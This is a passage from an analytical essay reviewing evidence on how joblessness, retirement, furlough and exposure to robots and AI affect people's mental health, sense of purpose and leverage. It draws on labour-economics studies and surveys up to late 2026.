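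Pierce and Schott found little relationship with suicide or liver disease. If despair alone were responsible, suicide should have risen too, so the pattern fits better with a combination of economic decline and available drugs. The result isn't entirely stable, since an earlier version of their paper reported higher suicide rates in the exposed counties.

Lost work therefore seems to have increased demand for opioids in some places, while supply largely determined how many people died. A jobless society with fewer dangerous drugs might have just as much despair and far fewer deaths. Even in the counties that lost a car plant, the extra deaths came to fewer than one adult in ten thousand a year. That is too few to reduce a community's influence directly. The deaths are relevant only if they indicate discouragement among the many people who survived, and death records don't show whether those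 people stopped voting or organising.

### Whether joblessness hurts less when it is common

Unemployment may hurt people because they are ashamed to be out of work when others expect them to have a job. That shame should fade as fewer people work. But the harm may instead come from missing what Jahoda called the latent functions of work, such as a daily routine and shared goals, in which case a society without jobs would deprive everyone of them.

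Clark (2003), in *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, tested the first idea on a British survey that had questioned the same people in seven rounds, using a standard questionnaire on psychological distress to measure well-being. Unemployed people felt better when more people in their region were out of work, or when their partner or another member of their household was. The pattern was far stronger for men, and it remained after Clark allowed for fixed differences between individuals. Clark, Knabe and Rätzel (2008), in *Unemployment as a social norm in Germany*, found that high regional unemployment made employed men less satisfied but affected unemployed men significantly less. They found no such difference among women.

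Pooled results give this idea less support. *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment* (2005), a meta-analysis of 104 studies, reports that the unemployment rate did not alter the relationship between unemployment and mental health. Picchio and Ubaldi found that unemployment did more harm to health where the rate was higher. The results may be compatible, because a high rate can reduce the shame of being unemployed while also making it harder to find another job. Where vacancies are few, the second effect could easily outweigh the first. This problem affects Clark's comparison of households less, because a partner's job loss hardly changes the number of local vacancies.

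International comparisons of the duty to work are also inconclusive, because the result depends heavily on one very large study. When Gedikli and colleagues grouped countries by how strongly people believed in that duty, the gap in well-being was about 0.20 SD in both groups. When they left that study out, the gap rose to 1.25 SD in the countries with the stronger norm.

Clark (2006), in *A Note on Unhappiness and Unemployment Duration*, found little evidence in three large European surveys from the 1990s that people get used to being unemployed. Both explanations can account for this, because long-term unemployed people still live among neighbours who expect them to work and still lack a routine. But the finding is evidence against the hope that individuals would adapt with time while the society around them stayed the same.

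### Unemployed people who retire

Retirement offers a better test, because an unemployed person's daily life hardly changes when she retires, but people stop calling her unemployed. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, followed people in a long-running German survey and found that unemployed people's life satisfaction rose substantially when they retired. A press report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014) puts the gain at about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, roughly twice what newlyweds gain. People who retired from a job were about as satisfied afterwards as before.

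Hetschko and colleagues attribute the gain to identity. Society expects able-bodied people of working age to have a job but doesn't expect this of pensioners, so unemployed people who retire no longer violate a social norm. The gain was larger for men, for whom the norm is presumably stronger, and larger still for people who had not chosen when to retire. In their VoxEU column, *How retiring makes unemployed happier*, the researchers add that retirement returned people to the level of satisfaction they had before they last became unemployed. They conclude that lost identity accounts for most of the lasting psychological harm of unemployment.

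Retirement changes more than identity. A retired person no longer has to apply for jobs and face rejection, and no official checks whether she is looking hard enough. Unemployed Finns also reported better mental health during the basic income trial, which removed such demands even though participants were still called unemployed. A pension may also feel more secure than unemployment benefit. The press report quoted by Marginal Revolution says that hope keeps people unhappy while they are unemployed. People who expect to work again keep measuring themselves against a goal they haven't reached. Retirement lets them give up that goal without shame, and the same might happen in a society that no longer expected anyone to work.

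The things retired people lack compared with employed people fit the identity explanation. In the meta-analysis of latent functions by Paul and colleagues, retired people had much more status (0.72 SD) and were much better off financially (0.83 SD) than unemployed people, but had somewhat less social contact (0.24 SD). The Germans who retired from work stayed as satisfied as before, whereas retired people should be nearly as unhappy as unemployed people if the latent functions as a whole mattered most.

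Life satisfaction can stay steady while purpose falls, so these results could miss the loss that matters here. Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans (2021) measured purpose directly in *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, using a panel of 8,113 American adults. Earlier studies had found that retired people reported less purpose than people in work, but those who lack purpose or are in poor health may be more likely to retire. To isolate the effect of retirement, the researchers used a statistical method based on the ages at which people qualify for a pension. They found that retirement increased people's sense of purpose by a sizeable amount. The increase came from people of lower socioeconomic status who had left jobs they disliked.

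This casts some doubt on the second link in the chain. A packer who has hated the warehouse for thirty years may have more purpose without it, as Lederman's low opinion of most jobs would suggest. The study is less reassuring about someone like the translator, who loved her work, and it offers little reassurance about people in their twenties. Pensioners can look back on their working lives and feel they have earned their free time, which a young person whom nobody has ever needed could not do.

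### A day's work a week, and furlough

AI may reduce the amount of work without abolishing it, so it matters how much work people need. *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone* (Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studied more than 70,000 people in a British survey between 2009 and 2018. When people who had been unemployed or economically inactive took a job of up to eight hours a week, their risk of poor mental health fell by about 30 per cent on average. Longer hours brought no clear further benefit.

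One working day can't structure a whole week and brings in little money, so the result suggests that much of the benefit comes from having a job at all. This fits the stigma explanation. But one day a week may be enough to provide colleagues and a shared goal, so the result doesn't rule out Jahoda's account. People may also take a small job because they have started to feel better.

The finding supports Keynes's proposal to share out the remaining work, at least as a way to protect mental health. Sharing would do less for people's leverage. If an economy needed only a fifth of today's labour, a general strike would withdraw only that fifth, whether a few people worked full time or everyone worked one day a week. Sharing would still spread that leverage across the population and give more people a reason to belong to a union.

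During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments separated pay and status from daily work on a scale no researcher could have arranged. The British furlough scheme paid most of the wages of people whose employers had no work for them, and they kept their contracts. *Mental and social wellbeing and the UK coronavirus job retention scheme* (Wels, Booth and colleagues, 2022) combined data from nine long-running British studies. Furloughed people reported somewhat lower life satisfaction and more loneliness than people who kept working, but they were less distressed than people who had lost their jobs.

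Furloughed people lost their tasks, routine and colleagues but kept most of their income, and nobody blamed them for being idle. They fared better than unemployed people, which suggests that money and status account for much of the protection that work provides. But furloughed people also expected to be called back, and someone replaced by AI might not. Many people who kept working during lockdowns also lost their usual routine and social contact, so comparing the two groups may understate what furloughed people lost.

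### How much harm would remain if nobody worked

The table gives two figures from Paul and colleagues for each thing a job provides: how much less of it unemployed people have, and how much mental health changes with one standard deviation of it when the others stay the same. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of the gap in mental health that each would predict.

| What a job provides | Unemployed people's deficit (SD) | Change in mental health per SD | Predicted gap in mental health (SD) |
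|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Regular activity | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The total is about 0.45 SD, close to the 0.51 that Paul and Moser found. If a public dividend replaced all the lost income, and joblessness carried no stigma because nobody had a job, the first two rows would disappear. The other four would still predict a gap of about 0.19 SD, or a little over two-fifths of the total. On this estimate, universal joblessness would still harm people, though considerably less than unemployment does now.

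The estimate assumes that the correlations are causal, but depressed people may judge their status or usefulness too harshly. Its coefficients also imply that retired people's deficits in status, shared goals, company and activity should make their mental health about 0.19 SD worse than that of people in work, yet the German retirees showed no such drop in life satisfaction. Life satisfaction is a different measure from mental health, and the rest or freedom of retirement may make up for these deficits. But if the latent functions matter less than the coefficients imply, the remaining harm would also be smaller than estimated.

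The harm could also be larger. Although students and homemakers have more of the latent functions than unemployed people do, Paul and colleagues suspect that both groups still depend on the world of work for them. Education resembles a job and prepares people for one, and many homemakers are on leave from an employer who must take them back. If work disappeared, a degree might lose its goal, and homemakers on leave would have no job to return to. On the other hand, people would find company more easily during the day if everyone else were free too.

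Evidence from retirement and furlough suggests that losing paid work does harm mainly through stigma and lost income, at least for life satisfaction and distress. Clark's household results also support this. The Rohingya trial suggests that stigma is not the whole explanation, since work helped people there even though joblessness was normal. Purpose is the least studied outcome, and the one study described here that measured it found a gain.

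If stigma is the main source of the distress, fewer people would despair in a society where nobody was ashamed of being jobless, which weakens the loss-of-meaning claim. But less distress could also make disempowerment easier. Clark found that the people whose well-being fell most when they became unemployed were less likely to stay unemployed, perhaps because they searched harder. He suggests this may help explain why unemployment persists once it becomes common, since it then hurts less and people have less reason to escape it. People who lose their jobs to AI without much pain might likewise have less reason to bargain for a share of the machines while they still can. They would then lose their influence through contentment, as in Krook's scenario of drift, rather than hopelessness.

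## Studies of workers exposed to robots and AI

Most of the people in those studies lost their jobs to recessions, foreign competition or plant closures rather than to machines. Research on automation compares places that installed many robots, or people whose work AI can do, with others that were less affected. It therefore also covers people who kept their jobs and worked alongside the machines. The loss-of-meaning claim implies that they would suffer too.

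### AI and employment in late 2026

AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States by late 2026. The unemployment rate was 4.1 per cent in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Much of the alarm about jobs comes from employers' announcements and executives' forecasts, which are easily mistaken for measured job losses.

US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November, 71 per cent more than in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of these, or 28 per cent, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). They blamed it for 142,393 cuts between January and November, 160 per cent more than a year earlier. Total announced cuts over the same period, however, fell by 41 per cent to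 692,510. More than half of that fall came from government, which had announced an exceptional number of cuts in 2025.

Employers' explanations are weak evidence, because a company with poor sales may prefer to tell investors that it is reorganising around AI. Some of the cuts are also years away. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Its home state of Ohio accounted for 15,790 of that month's cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier, and the company's plan probably explains much of the increase.

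Workers report far more job losses to AI than employers do. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3 per cent of 1,250 American workers said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Twice as many said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and three times as many said AI had helped them to a promotion. Applied to the whole American workforce, 3 per cent would be nearly 5 million people, whereas employers have blamed AI for 214,218 cuts since 2023. Many employers never announce their cuts, and many workers can only guess why they were dismissed. The 3 per cent also represents fewer than forty people, so a few careless answers would change it considerably.

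The best measurements come from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no sign of economy-wide job displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

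The 19 per cent figure is the gap in young people's employment between exposed and unexposed occupations, not the share of young people who lost their jobs. For example, if an exposed occupation and an unexposed one each started with 100 young workers and the unexposed one now employs 110, the exposed one employs about 89. Most of the gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace human work. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use AI to assist that work.

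Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these figures as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. In the November 2025 version of the paper, they found a 16 per cent decline after allowing for shocks that affected whole firms, such as a fall in sales. With the newer data, results that allow for such shocks depend more on how they set up their model.

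*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined government survey data for June to August 2026, when most new graduates look for work. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 had not jumped compared with earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this wider measure had not risen significantly either.

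Both findings can be correct. A graduate who trained as a programmer and now works in a café isn't on a software company's payroll, but isn't unemployed either. If many young people are in this position, AI may have kept them out of the career they chose, even though they have jobs. This loss affects their sense of purpose more than their income, and neither unemployment rates nor layoff announcements capture it.

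Individual accounts are weak evidence about causes. Irene Chang, a new engineering graduate, told NPR (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that she had sent about 450 applications and had 19 interviews but no offers. She can't know how many of those rejections were related to AI. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the payroll study, suggests that people in her position are likely to ask whether they aren't good enough. If so, lost opportunities could produce self-doubt more readily than political anger, because a firm that never advertised a job has not visibly wronged anyone.

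The commentary also points out that beginners learn judgement by searching for information, writing first drafts and filling in spreadsheets. When AI takes over these tasks, fewer people become experts. Even if a trade's current members keep their jobs until they retire, this could reduce people's leverage over time, because young people who never enter the trade don't learn its skills or join its union.

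Forecasts differ even among people who run AI companies. Fairlie and Wu contrast Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs with Altman's remark that he had expected more displacement by now. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, calls talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". The labour economist Guy Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, doubts that AI will cause lasting mass unemployment, but expects much unpleasant disruption, more of it within jobs than between them. If he is right, AI will affect most people by changing their daily work, and employment figures will not capture most of that effect.

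### How exposure studies work

Nobody can randomly assign robots to towns, so researchers compare places that differ in how exposed their industries were. The usual score for robots multiplies the share of a town's workers in each industry by the number of robots that industry added nationally for every 1,000 workers, and then sums the results:

exposure = sum over industries of (share of workers × robots added per 1,000 workers).

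In an invented example, carmakers added 20 robots per 1,000 workers, food companies added 2 and other industries added none. A town with 30 per cent of its workers in car plants and 10 per cent in food has an exposure of 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.2. A town with 5 per cent in car plants and 10 per cent in food has an exposure of 1.2. If the increase in deaths per 100,000 people is then 40 larger in the first town than in the second, a researcher would divide 40 by the difference in exposure, which is 5, and estimate 8 extra deaths per 100,000 people for each additional robot per 1,000 workers. Real studies do this with hundreds of local areas and adjust for other differences between them.

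Cause and effect could run the other way in this comparison. American carmakers might have bought robots because too many of their workers were ill or addicted to drugs. Researchers therefore often predict American exposure from the number of robots that the same industries installed in other countries. German and Danish factories don't buy robots because of addiction among American workers, so the predicted part of American exposure should reflect progress in the technology. The method can still fail if something else, such as cheap Chinese imports, affected the same industries on both continents, so careful studies also account for trade.

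Exposure to AI is harder to measure than exposure to robots because nobody has counted AI systems industry by industry the way manufacturers count robots. Most researchers ask experts or language models which tasks in each occupation AI could do or speed up, or compare job descriptions with patents. The resulting scores estimate what AI could do, so a worker with a high score may never have used it.

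Exposure studies compare people with one another, so they miss anything that affects everyone equally. This limitation matters especially for the loss-of-meaning claim. If AI made everyone in a country feel slightly more superfluous, the exposed and unexposed groups would decline by the same amount, and the estimated effect would be zero.

### Robots, injuries and deaths

Robots seem to have made factory work safer while making life worse in the surrounding community. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (2022), by Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, compared American commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. Zones with one standard deviation more exposure to robots had about 1.2 fewer injuries a year for every 100 workers, but they also had significantly more deaths from drugs and alcohol, and more mental health problems.

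Gihleb and colleagues used a German survey that questions the same people repeatedly to compare each person's health before and after their exposure to robots changed. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation reduced the physical intensity of work by 4 per cent and disability by 5 per cent. They found no significant effect on mental health, job satisfaction or life satisfaction.

In *Death by Robots?*, O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022) estimated that each additional robot per 1,000 workers in the United States between 1993 and 2007 led to about 8 more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, and nearly 4 more per 100,000 women of the same age. The increase for men was small relative to their usual death rate of roughly 500 per 100,000. Suicides rose among middle-aged men, and overdose deaths among men of all working ages and women in their twenties. Automation accounted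 for about 12 per cent of the increase in overdose deaths among working-age adults over the period.

These are deaths in whole communities, so some of the dead may have been relatives of laid-off workers, or young people who never found factory work. Automation also lowered wages and employment in exposed areas, so poverty may explain much of what looks like despair, as it may for the Pennsylvania layoffs.

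The better results in Germany are partly due to what the researchers measured. The German survey followed individuals, most of whom kept working, and asked how they felt. The American data covered everyone in an area, including people who had lost jobs or never got one. The German study therefore mainly measured the effects of working beside robots, while the American studies also captured what happened when the work disappeared.

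But robots also seem to have affected employment differently in the two countries. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues found that German manufacturing lost jobs to robots but that new service jobs offset the losses. Existing factory workers were more likely to stay with their employer, often by taking on new tasks in the same plant. Young people entering the labour market bore most of the adjustment because fewer factory jobs were open to them. American payroll records now show a similar pattern for AI.

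Stronger safety nets and a smaller supply of opioids may have limited deaths after job losses in Europe, and they probably helped Germans here too. O'Brien and colleagues found support for these explanations within the United States. The effects on middle-aged men were smaller in states with stronger safety nets. They were larger in states with lower minimum wages and in states with "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers in unionised workplaces decline to pay them.

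The union result suggests that workers despaired more where they already had less leverage. This is what one would expect if powerlessness leads to hopelessness, whereas the loss-of-meaning claim says that hopelessness leads to powerlessness. The states differ in many other ways, so the result is far from proof. Still, a worker whose union can negotiate retraining or a pension has more reason to believe that her actions matter when robots are introduced, and German unions and works councils often have that power.

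### Robots and the meaning of work

Deaths and depression are crude measures of purpose, since a person can find work pointless without becoming ill. *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2024) examined more directly whether robots make work less meaningful, combining surveys of workers in 20 European countries with data on robots in 14 industries between 2005 and 2021. Doubling the number of robots relative to workers reduced how meaningful people found their work by 0.9 per cent and their autonomy by 1 per cent. People also felt less connected to others at work, but the researchers found no harm to their sense of competence.

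These effects are small and concern meaning at work rather than meaning in life. They were measured only in people who still had jobs, which excludes anyone a robot had pushed out of the industry. Still, these are among the few results that isolate how a machine affects the meaning of a job that continues, and their direction is consistent with the claim.

The finding about autonomy is more relevant to influence. The loss of autonomy was concentrated among people who mainly did routine tasks, probably because a robot sets the pace for whoever loads it. People who dealt with others or used computers at work coped better. Nikolova and colleagues suggest that a computer gives its user some control, whereas an industrial robot tends to take control away. AI could do either. A consultant who asks a language model for three drafts and rejects two controls the work, but a warehouse worker who follows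 an algorithm's route does not.

*The impact of perceived algorithmic management on employees' physical and mental health* examines software that allocates and supervises work. It considers two ways such software could harm workers' health: by frustrating their autonomy and by making them anxious about being replaced. Both can affect workers who keep their jobs. An employee whose schedule, tasks and evaluation all come from software has few chances to see her own decisions make a difference, and the revised theory of learned helplessness suggests that people need such chances to believe they have control.

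### AI and workers' wellbeing in Germany

Giuntella, König and Stella (2025) applied the same approach to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Wellbeing of Workers*, using data from the long-running German survey for 2000 to 2020. They scored each person's exposure to AI by their first occupation, so someone who started as a translator and left the field because of AI still counts as exposed. They then checked whether exposed and unexposed workers had followed similar trends before AI spread through German firms, and whether they diverged afterwards.

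The researchers found no significant harm to wellbeing or mental health. Exposed workers' physical health may have improved slightly, mainly among those without a university degree, perhaps because their jobs became less strenuous. When the researchers instead used workers' self-reported exposure to AI, they found small declines in job and life satisfaction.

The two results could differ because measuring exposure by occupation gives two accountants the same score even if only one of them works with AI. Workers' own reports may also be biased, since those who are unhappy for other reasons may be more inclined to notice and resent a new system.

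The study's larger limitation is that its data stop in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The AI of those years sorted invoices, recommended products and detected faulty parts. Machine translation was already good, so translators might have felt its effects, but few teachers, lawyers or programmers had used a system that could do the central part of their jobs. The study is good evidence that earlier AI did not make German workers miserable, but it cannot show how they respond to systems that do a day's skilled work unaided.

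Germany's labour institutions also make it a favourable place to introduce AI, as they did for robots. A similar study in the United States might find more harm even with the same technology.

### Whether AI reaches the work people enjoy

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, compared job satisfaction with exposure to automation across 417 occupations. With automation scores from 2013, jobs that were easier to automate tended to be less satisfying, as earlier research had found. That pattern supported many people's hope that machines would take over boring work and leave the interesting part. With scores from 2023, which reflect language models, the relationship weakened or even reversed. Teachers, therapists and senior executives are among those who find their work satisfying and now have high exposure.

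Only the automation scores changed between the two comparisons, so the analysis doesn't show that anyone has become less satisfied. Different research teams produced the two sets of scores using different definitions of "automatable", which may account for some of the shift. O'Neill and colleagues also averaged satisfaction and meaning into one figure, although the two can move in opposite directions.

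AI may take over the pleasant tasks in a job or the tedious ones. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked 202 American workers to rate tasks they knew well, 171 in all, on 33 questions, such as whether a task was pointless, whether it needed new ideas and whether it made them happy. The researchers then had a language model, GPT-4o, imitate workers in other occupations to produce ratings for 10,131 tasks. They classed a task as exposed if it scored in the top quarter of an index based on AI patents, and compared 3,179 exposed computer tasks with 2,349 unexposed ones.

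Exposed and less exposed tasks differed by at least a tenth of a point on a five-point scale in seven of the 33 questions. Exposed tasks scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom in how to do them, while less exposed tasks scored higher for awareness of other people's emotions, in-person contact, building relationships and social connection. For example, an art director's basic layouts were exposed, but a counsellor's conversations with a troubled student were not.

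A threshold of a tenth of a point is low, although Ranjit and colleagues found larger differences within some sectors. Their results also depend heavily on the language model's ratings, which differed from an individual worker's by 1.1 points on average, only slightly more than workers differed from each other. Adding the model's ratings to the workers' made the combined ratings more reliable, but adding randomly shuffled model ratings gave almost three-quarters of the same improvement. When they used human ratings alone, six of the seven differences remained. The exception was creativity, so the evidence is weakest for the finding most likely to be quoted, that AI is set to take over creative tasks in particular.

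The study also asked whether a task felt meaningful or worthwhile, whether it was pointless, and whether giving it up would reduce the worker's influence. None of these measures is among the seven that differed. The study therefore supports the view that AI reaches tasks people enjoy and do in their own way, but it gives no sign that AI reaches the most meaningful tasks more than others.

This partly answers the concern about teachers and therapists. Their occupations as a whole are exposed to AI, but their tasks with students and patients are less so. If AI marks homework and writes case notes, a teacher may spend more of her job on the work that makes her matter to others. Ranjit and colleagues warn that AI could instead write her emails and feedback, making her dealings with students less personal. The same technology could lead to either outcome, depending on who decides how a school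 uses it.

They also suggest designs that leave people in charge of the enjoyable part. A writing assistant could ask for the worker's own ideas before it produces a draft, and a worker could mark the steps she wants to do herself. Employers might well accept this where it costs little. But if a rival's designer accepts complete AI layouts and finishes in half the time, a designer who insists on starting from her own sketch becomes expensive, much like the worker in Gans's model.

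### Fear of replacement

A worker can fear replacement without having lost any tasks. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review written for psychiatrists, distinguishes the fear of losing income from the fear "that one's role may no longer be needed". Someone with savings may have only the second fear, which a public dividend would do little to relieve. This second fear is the closest that clinical research comes to the translator's situation.

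Such fear is far more common than job loss. *Psychological impacts of AI-induced job displacement among Indian IT professionals* cites a survey of Indian white-collar workers in which 68 per cent feared that AI could automate their roles within five years. By comparison, 3 per cent of American workers report having lost a job to AI, although the countries and questions differ. The Indian survey also asked about possibility, and a person can think their role could be automated without worrying much about it.

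People who fear replacement tend to feel worse. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of AI's dangers to workers, reports that a greater sense of threat is associated with less happiness, and that perceived displacement can increase anxiety and depression. *Perceived risk of technological displacement and mental health among young workers*, which uses a 2023 social survey from China, finds that young workers who thought technology might displace them reported poorer mental health. Expecting to become unemployed, considering themselves worse off than others, and being pessimistic about their future families accounted for part of this association.

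The last of these brings the finding close to hopelessness, because it shows the fear extending beyond work to marriage and children. But the researchers surveyed each person only once, and depression could make people pessimistic about their job, status and family. Researchers would need an experiment, or a study that followed the same young people over time, to find out how much of the distress the fear causes.

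Job loss, changed tasks and fear of replacement need different remedies, and few studies measure more than one of them well.

| Evidence | Job loss | Changed tasks | Fear of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US payroll records (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Yes, mainly as jobs never offered | No | No |
| US deaths and robots (O'Brien and colleagues) | Mixed with the other two | Mixed | Mixed |
| German workers and robots (Gihleb and colleagues) | Little, since most kept working | Yes | Not separately |
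| European workers and robots (Nikolova and colleagues) | No, only people with jobs | Yes | Not separately |
| German workers and AI (Giuntella and colleagues) | Partly | Partly | Not separately |
| Task ratings (Ranjit and colleagues) | No | Potential change only | No |
| Young Chinese workers | No | No | Yes |

The worst outcome, extra deaths, occurred in parts of the United States where jobs and wages also fell. Among people who kept their jobs, the European robot study found small losses of meaning and autonomy, while the German studies detected no harm to mental health. Fear of robots and AI is associated with distress even among workers whose jobs have not yet changed, but this is the weakest evidence on cause and effect.

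These findings modestly support the second link in the chain. Working alongside machines seems to reduce workers' sense of purpose, but far less than the philosophical arguments suggest, and mostly when the machines also reduce workers' control. Today's AI may have a larger effect because, unlike factory robots, it can sometimes do managers' work, such as writing reports, better than they can. The studies can't show whether workers who find their jobs less meaningful also become less active as citizens or union members, because none of them tracked what workers later did in those roles.

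## Surveys of purpose, hope and attitudes to AI

In 2024 the Japanese government began asking people to rate their ikigai from 0 to 10, where 0 means they feel no purpose or meaning in life at all. The economist Betsey Stevenson reports in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* that people with low scores were much more likely than people with high scores to do little or no volunteering and community activity. This pattern fits the loss-of-meaning claim, but it would also appear if taking part gave people purpose, which is closer to Stevenson's interpretation, or if poor health reduced both. Volunteers also don't necessarily vote or join unions.

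Most surveys have the same difficulty with cause and effect, but they reach the many people whose jobs AI has not yet changed.

### Income and purpose

Stevenson asks whether the promised wealth from AI, which would make everyone far richer, would also give people more meaning. The wealth would probably make them more satisfied. In Gallup polls from 2019 to 2021, the correlation between a country's average life satisfaction and the logarithm of its income per person was about 0.8, and each doubling of income was associated with about the same rise in satisfaction.

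Purpose follows a different pattern. Oishi and Diener compared countries using Gallup's question "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?" People in poor countries were more likely to say yes, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how religious people were. Stevenson adds that average income has little to do with whether people felt proud of something they did the day before, or did something interesting. Within Japan, richer people report somewhat more ikigai, but the link is much weaker than the one between income and life satisfaction.

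Religion could explain the gap in purpose between rich and poor countries in two ways. If people get their purpose from faith rather than from poverty, a country that AI makes rich need not lose purpose as long as its people stay religious. But if countries become less religious because they get richer, then controlling for religion hides one way that wealth reduces purpose. A single comparison between countries cannot show which explanation is right.

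In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, the economist Ioana Marinescu presumes that something in rich countries undermines people's sense of meaning, but stresses that the evidence is only correlational. She also notes that American women's life satisfaction fell over several decades while their economic position improved. It fell among both employed and stay-at-home mothers, so she suspects that the cause was a new expectation that women should succeed both at work and at home. If she is right, what a society expects of people without jobs could affect them more than the size of their dividend. Stevenson concludes that income alone does very little for meaning, and that the wealth AI creates can't be relied on to make up for lost meaning.

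Surveys also need a baseline, because many people already lack a clear purpose. Opinium's *UK Life Purpose Report 2026* (2026) found that 32 per cent of 2,000 British adults surveyed in October 2026 said they knew their life purpose, and 11 per cent said they both knew it and were living it fully. Knowing one's "life purpose" is a demanding standard, and far more people would probably say that their life has some purpose. Still, if a survey in 2030 found that two-thirds of people did not know their life purpose, that would not be evidence that AI was the cause.

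Among those who believed that there is such a thing as a life purpose, 67 per cent found it in their loved ones, 37 per cent in health and wellbeing and 36 per cent in hobbies. Work was not among the top three. Yet the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a survey that Elon University published in October, found that 70 per cent of American workers call paid work extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose. The answers are compatible, since someone can think her job very important and still name her children first. They suggest that people who lost their work would still have what they value most, though they would lose something important to them.

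### Why people work

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in June and July 2026, about 2,000 each in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Julian Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and at the AI company Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. Across the four countries, 81 per cent of respondents were satisfied with their jobs.

He asked workers how important various things were to their working life, on a four-point scale, and combined eight of the answers into four scores. These cover pay and benefits; purpose, learning and contributing to society, which he calls intrinsic; belonging and socialising; and status or recognition. He then classified each worker by their highest score. The table also shows how many workers said they would keep their job even if offered a guaranteed income of 120 per cent of their salary to leave.

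| Country | Intrinsic | Community | Status | Pay | Would refuse 120% of salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 30% | 28% | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| India | 35% | 22% | 27% | 15% | 29% |
| Britain | 34% | 24% | 10% | 32% | 16% |
| United States | 34% | 18% | 11% | 38% | 18% |
| All four | 33% | 23% | 17% | 26% | 20% |

The Indian figures come from an unusual group because Jacobs recruited people online. In the Indian sample, 77 per cent had a degree and 84 per cent had white-collar jobs.

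On these figures, only about a quarter of workers work mainly for money, but that share depends on how Jacobs handled ties. About 2,000 of the 6,224 workers he classified gave their highest score to two or three motives. He assigned each of them to whichever of their tied motives the fewest workers had scored that highly. Top scores were most common for pay, so people who cared equally about pay and purpose usually count as intrinsically motivated. If he had assigned every tied worker to pay, its share could have been as high as 58 per cent. His data support the more modest conclusion that, for most workers, something else matters at least as much as pay.

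The motives hardly vary with income. Intrinsic workers make up 32 per cent of people in low-income households, 33 per cent in middle-income ones and 34 per cent in high-income ones. They make up 38 per cent of professionals, 33 per cent of craft workers and 31 per cent of people in services and sales. This counts against the idea that only academics and other professionals care about meaningful work. But Jacobs asked what was important to people, and a job may not provide it. A warehouse packer can think purpose very important and find none in the job, which would explain why Americans of lower socioeconomic status gained purpose when they retired.

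### What people would accept to leave their jobs

To find out how attached people were to their jobs, Jacobs offered them a guaranteed income, with their existing benefits, if they quit. The offers started at 60 per cent of their salary and rose in steps of 10 points to 120 per cent. By 80 per cent, a slight majority would quit, and at full salary about three-quarters would. A fifth refused every offer.

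The share who refused everything was 21 per cent among people on low incomes, 18 per cent on middle incomes and 22 per cent on high incomes. It was 21 per cent among white-collar workers and 17 per cent among blue-collar workers. The share varied more by motive. It was 23 per cent among people motivated by the work itself, 17 per cent among those who valued community or status, and 14 per cent among those who worked mainly for pay.

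The extra attachment is small in money terms, though. After Jacobs adjusted for income, occupation and other differences, intrinsic workers who accepted an offer wanted about 2 per cent of salary more than those who worked for pay. The difference rose to nearly 6 per cent when he included people who refused every offer. On a salary of $60,000, that is about $1,100 to $3,500 a year. Workers who valued status accepted the lowest offers, perhaps because the income would support them while they looked for something more prestigious. Of these workers, 55 per cent would look for other paid work or start a business if they lost their jobs but had a basic income.

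No respondent had to quit, so these answers may not predict what people would do. Jacobs warns that respondents may exaggerate their attachment to work when their answers have no consequences. Evidence from Swedish lottery winners, who reduced their earnings only modestly, suggests instead that respondents understate it. A prize may not replace a salary for life, but if three-quarters of people really wanted to stop working, more winners would probably have done so.

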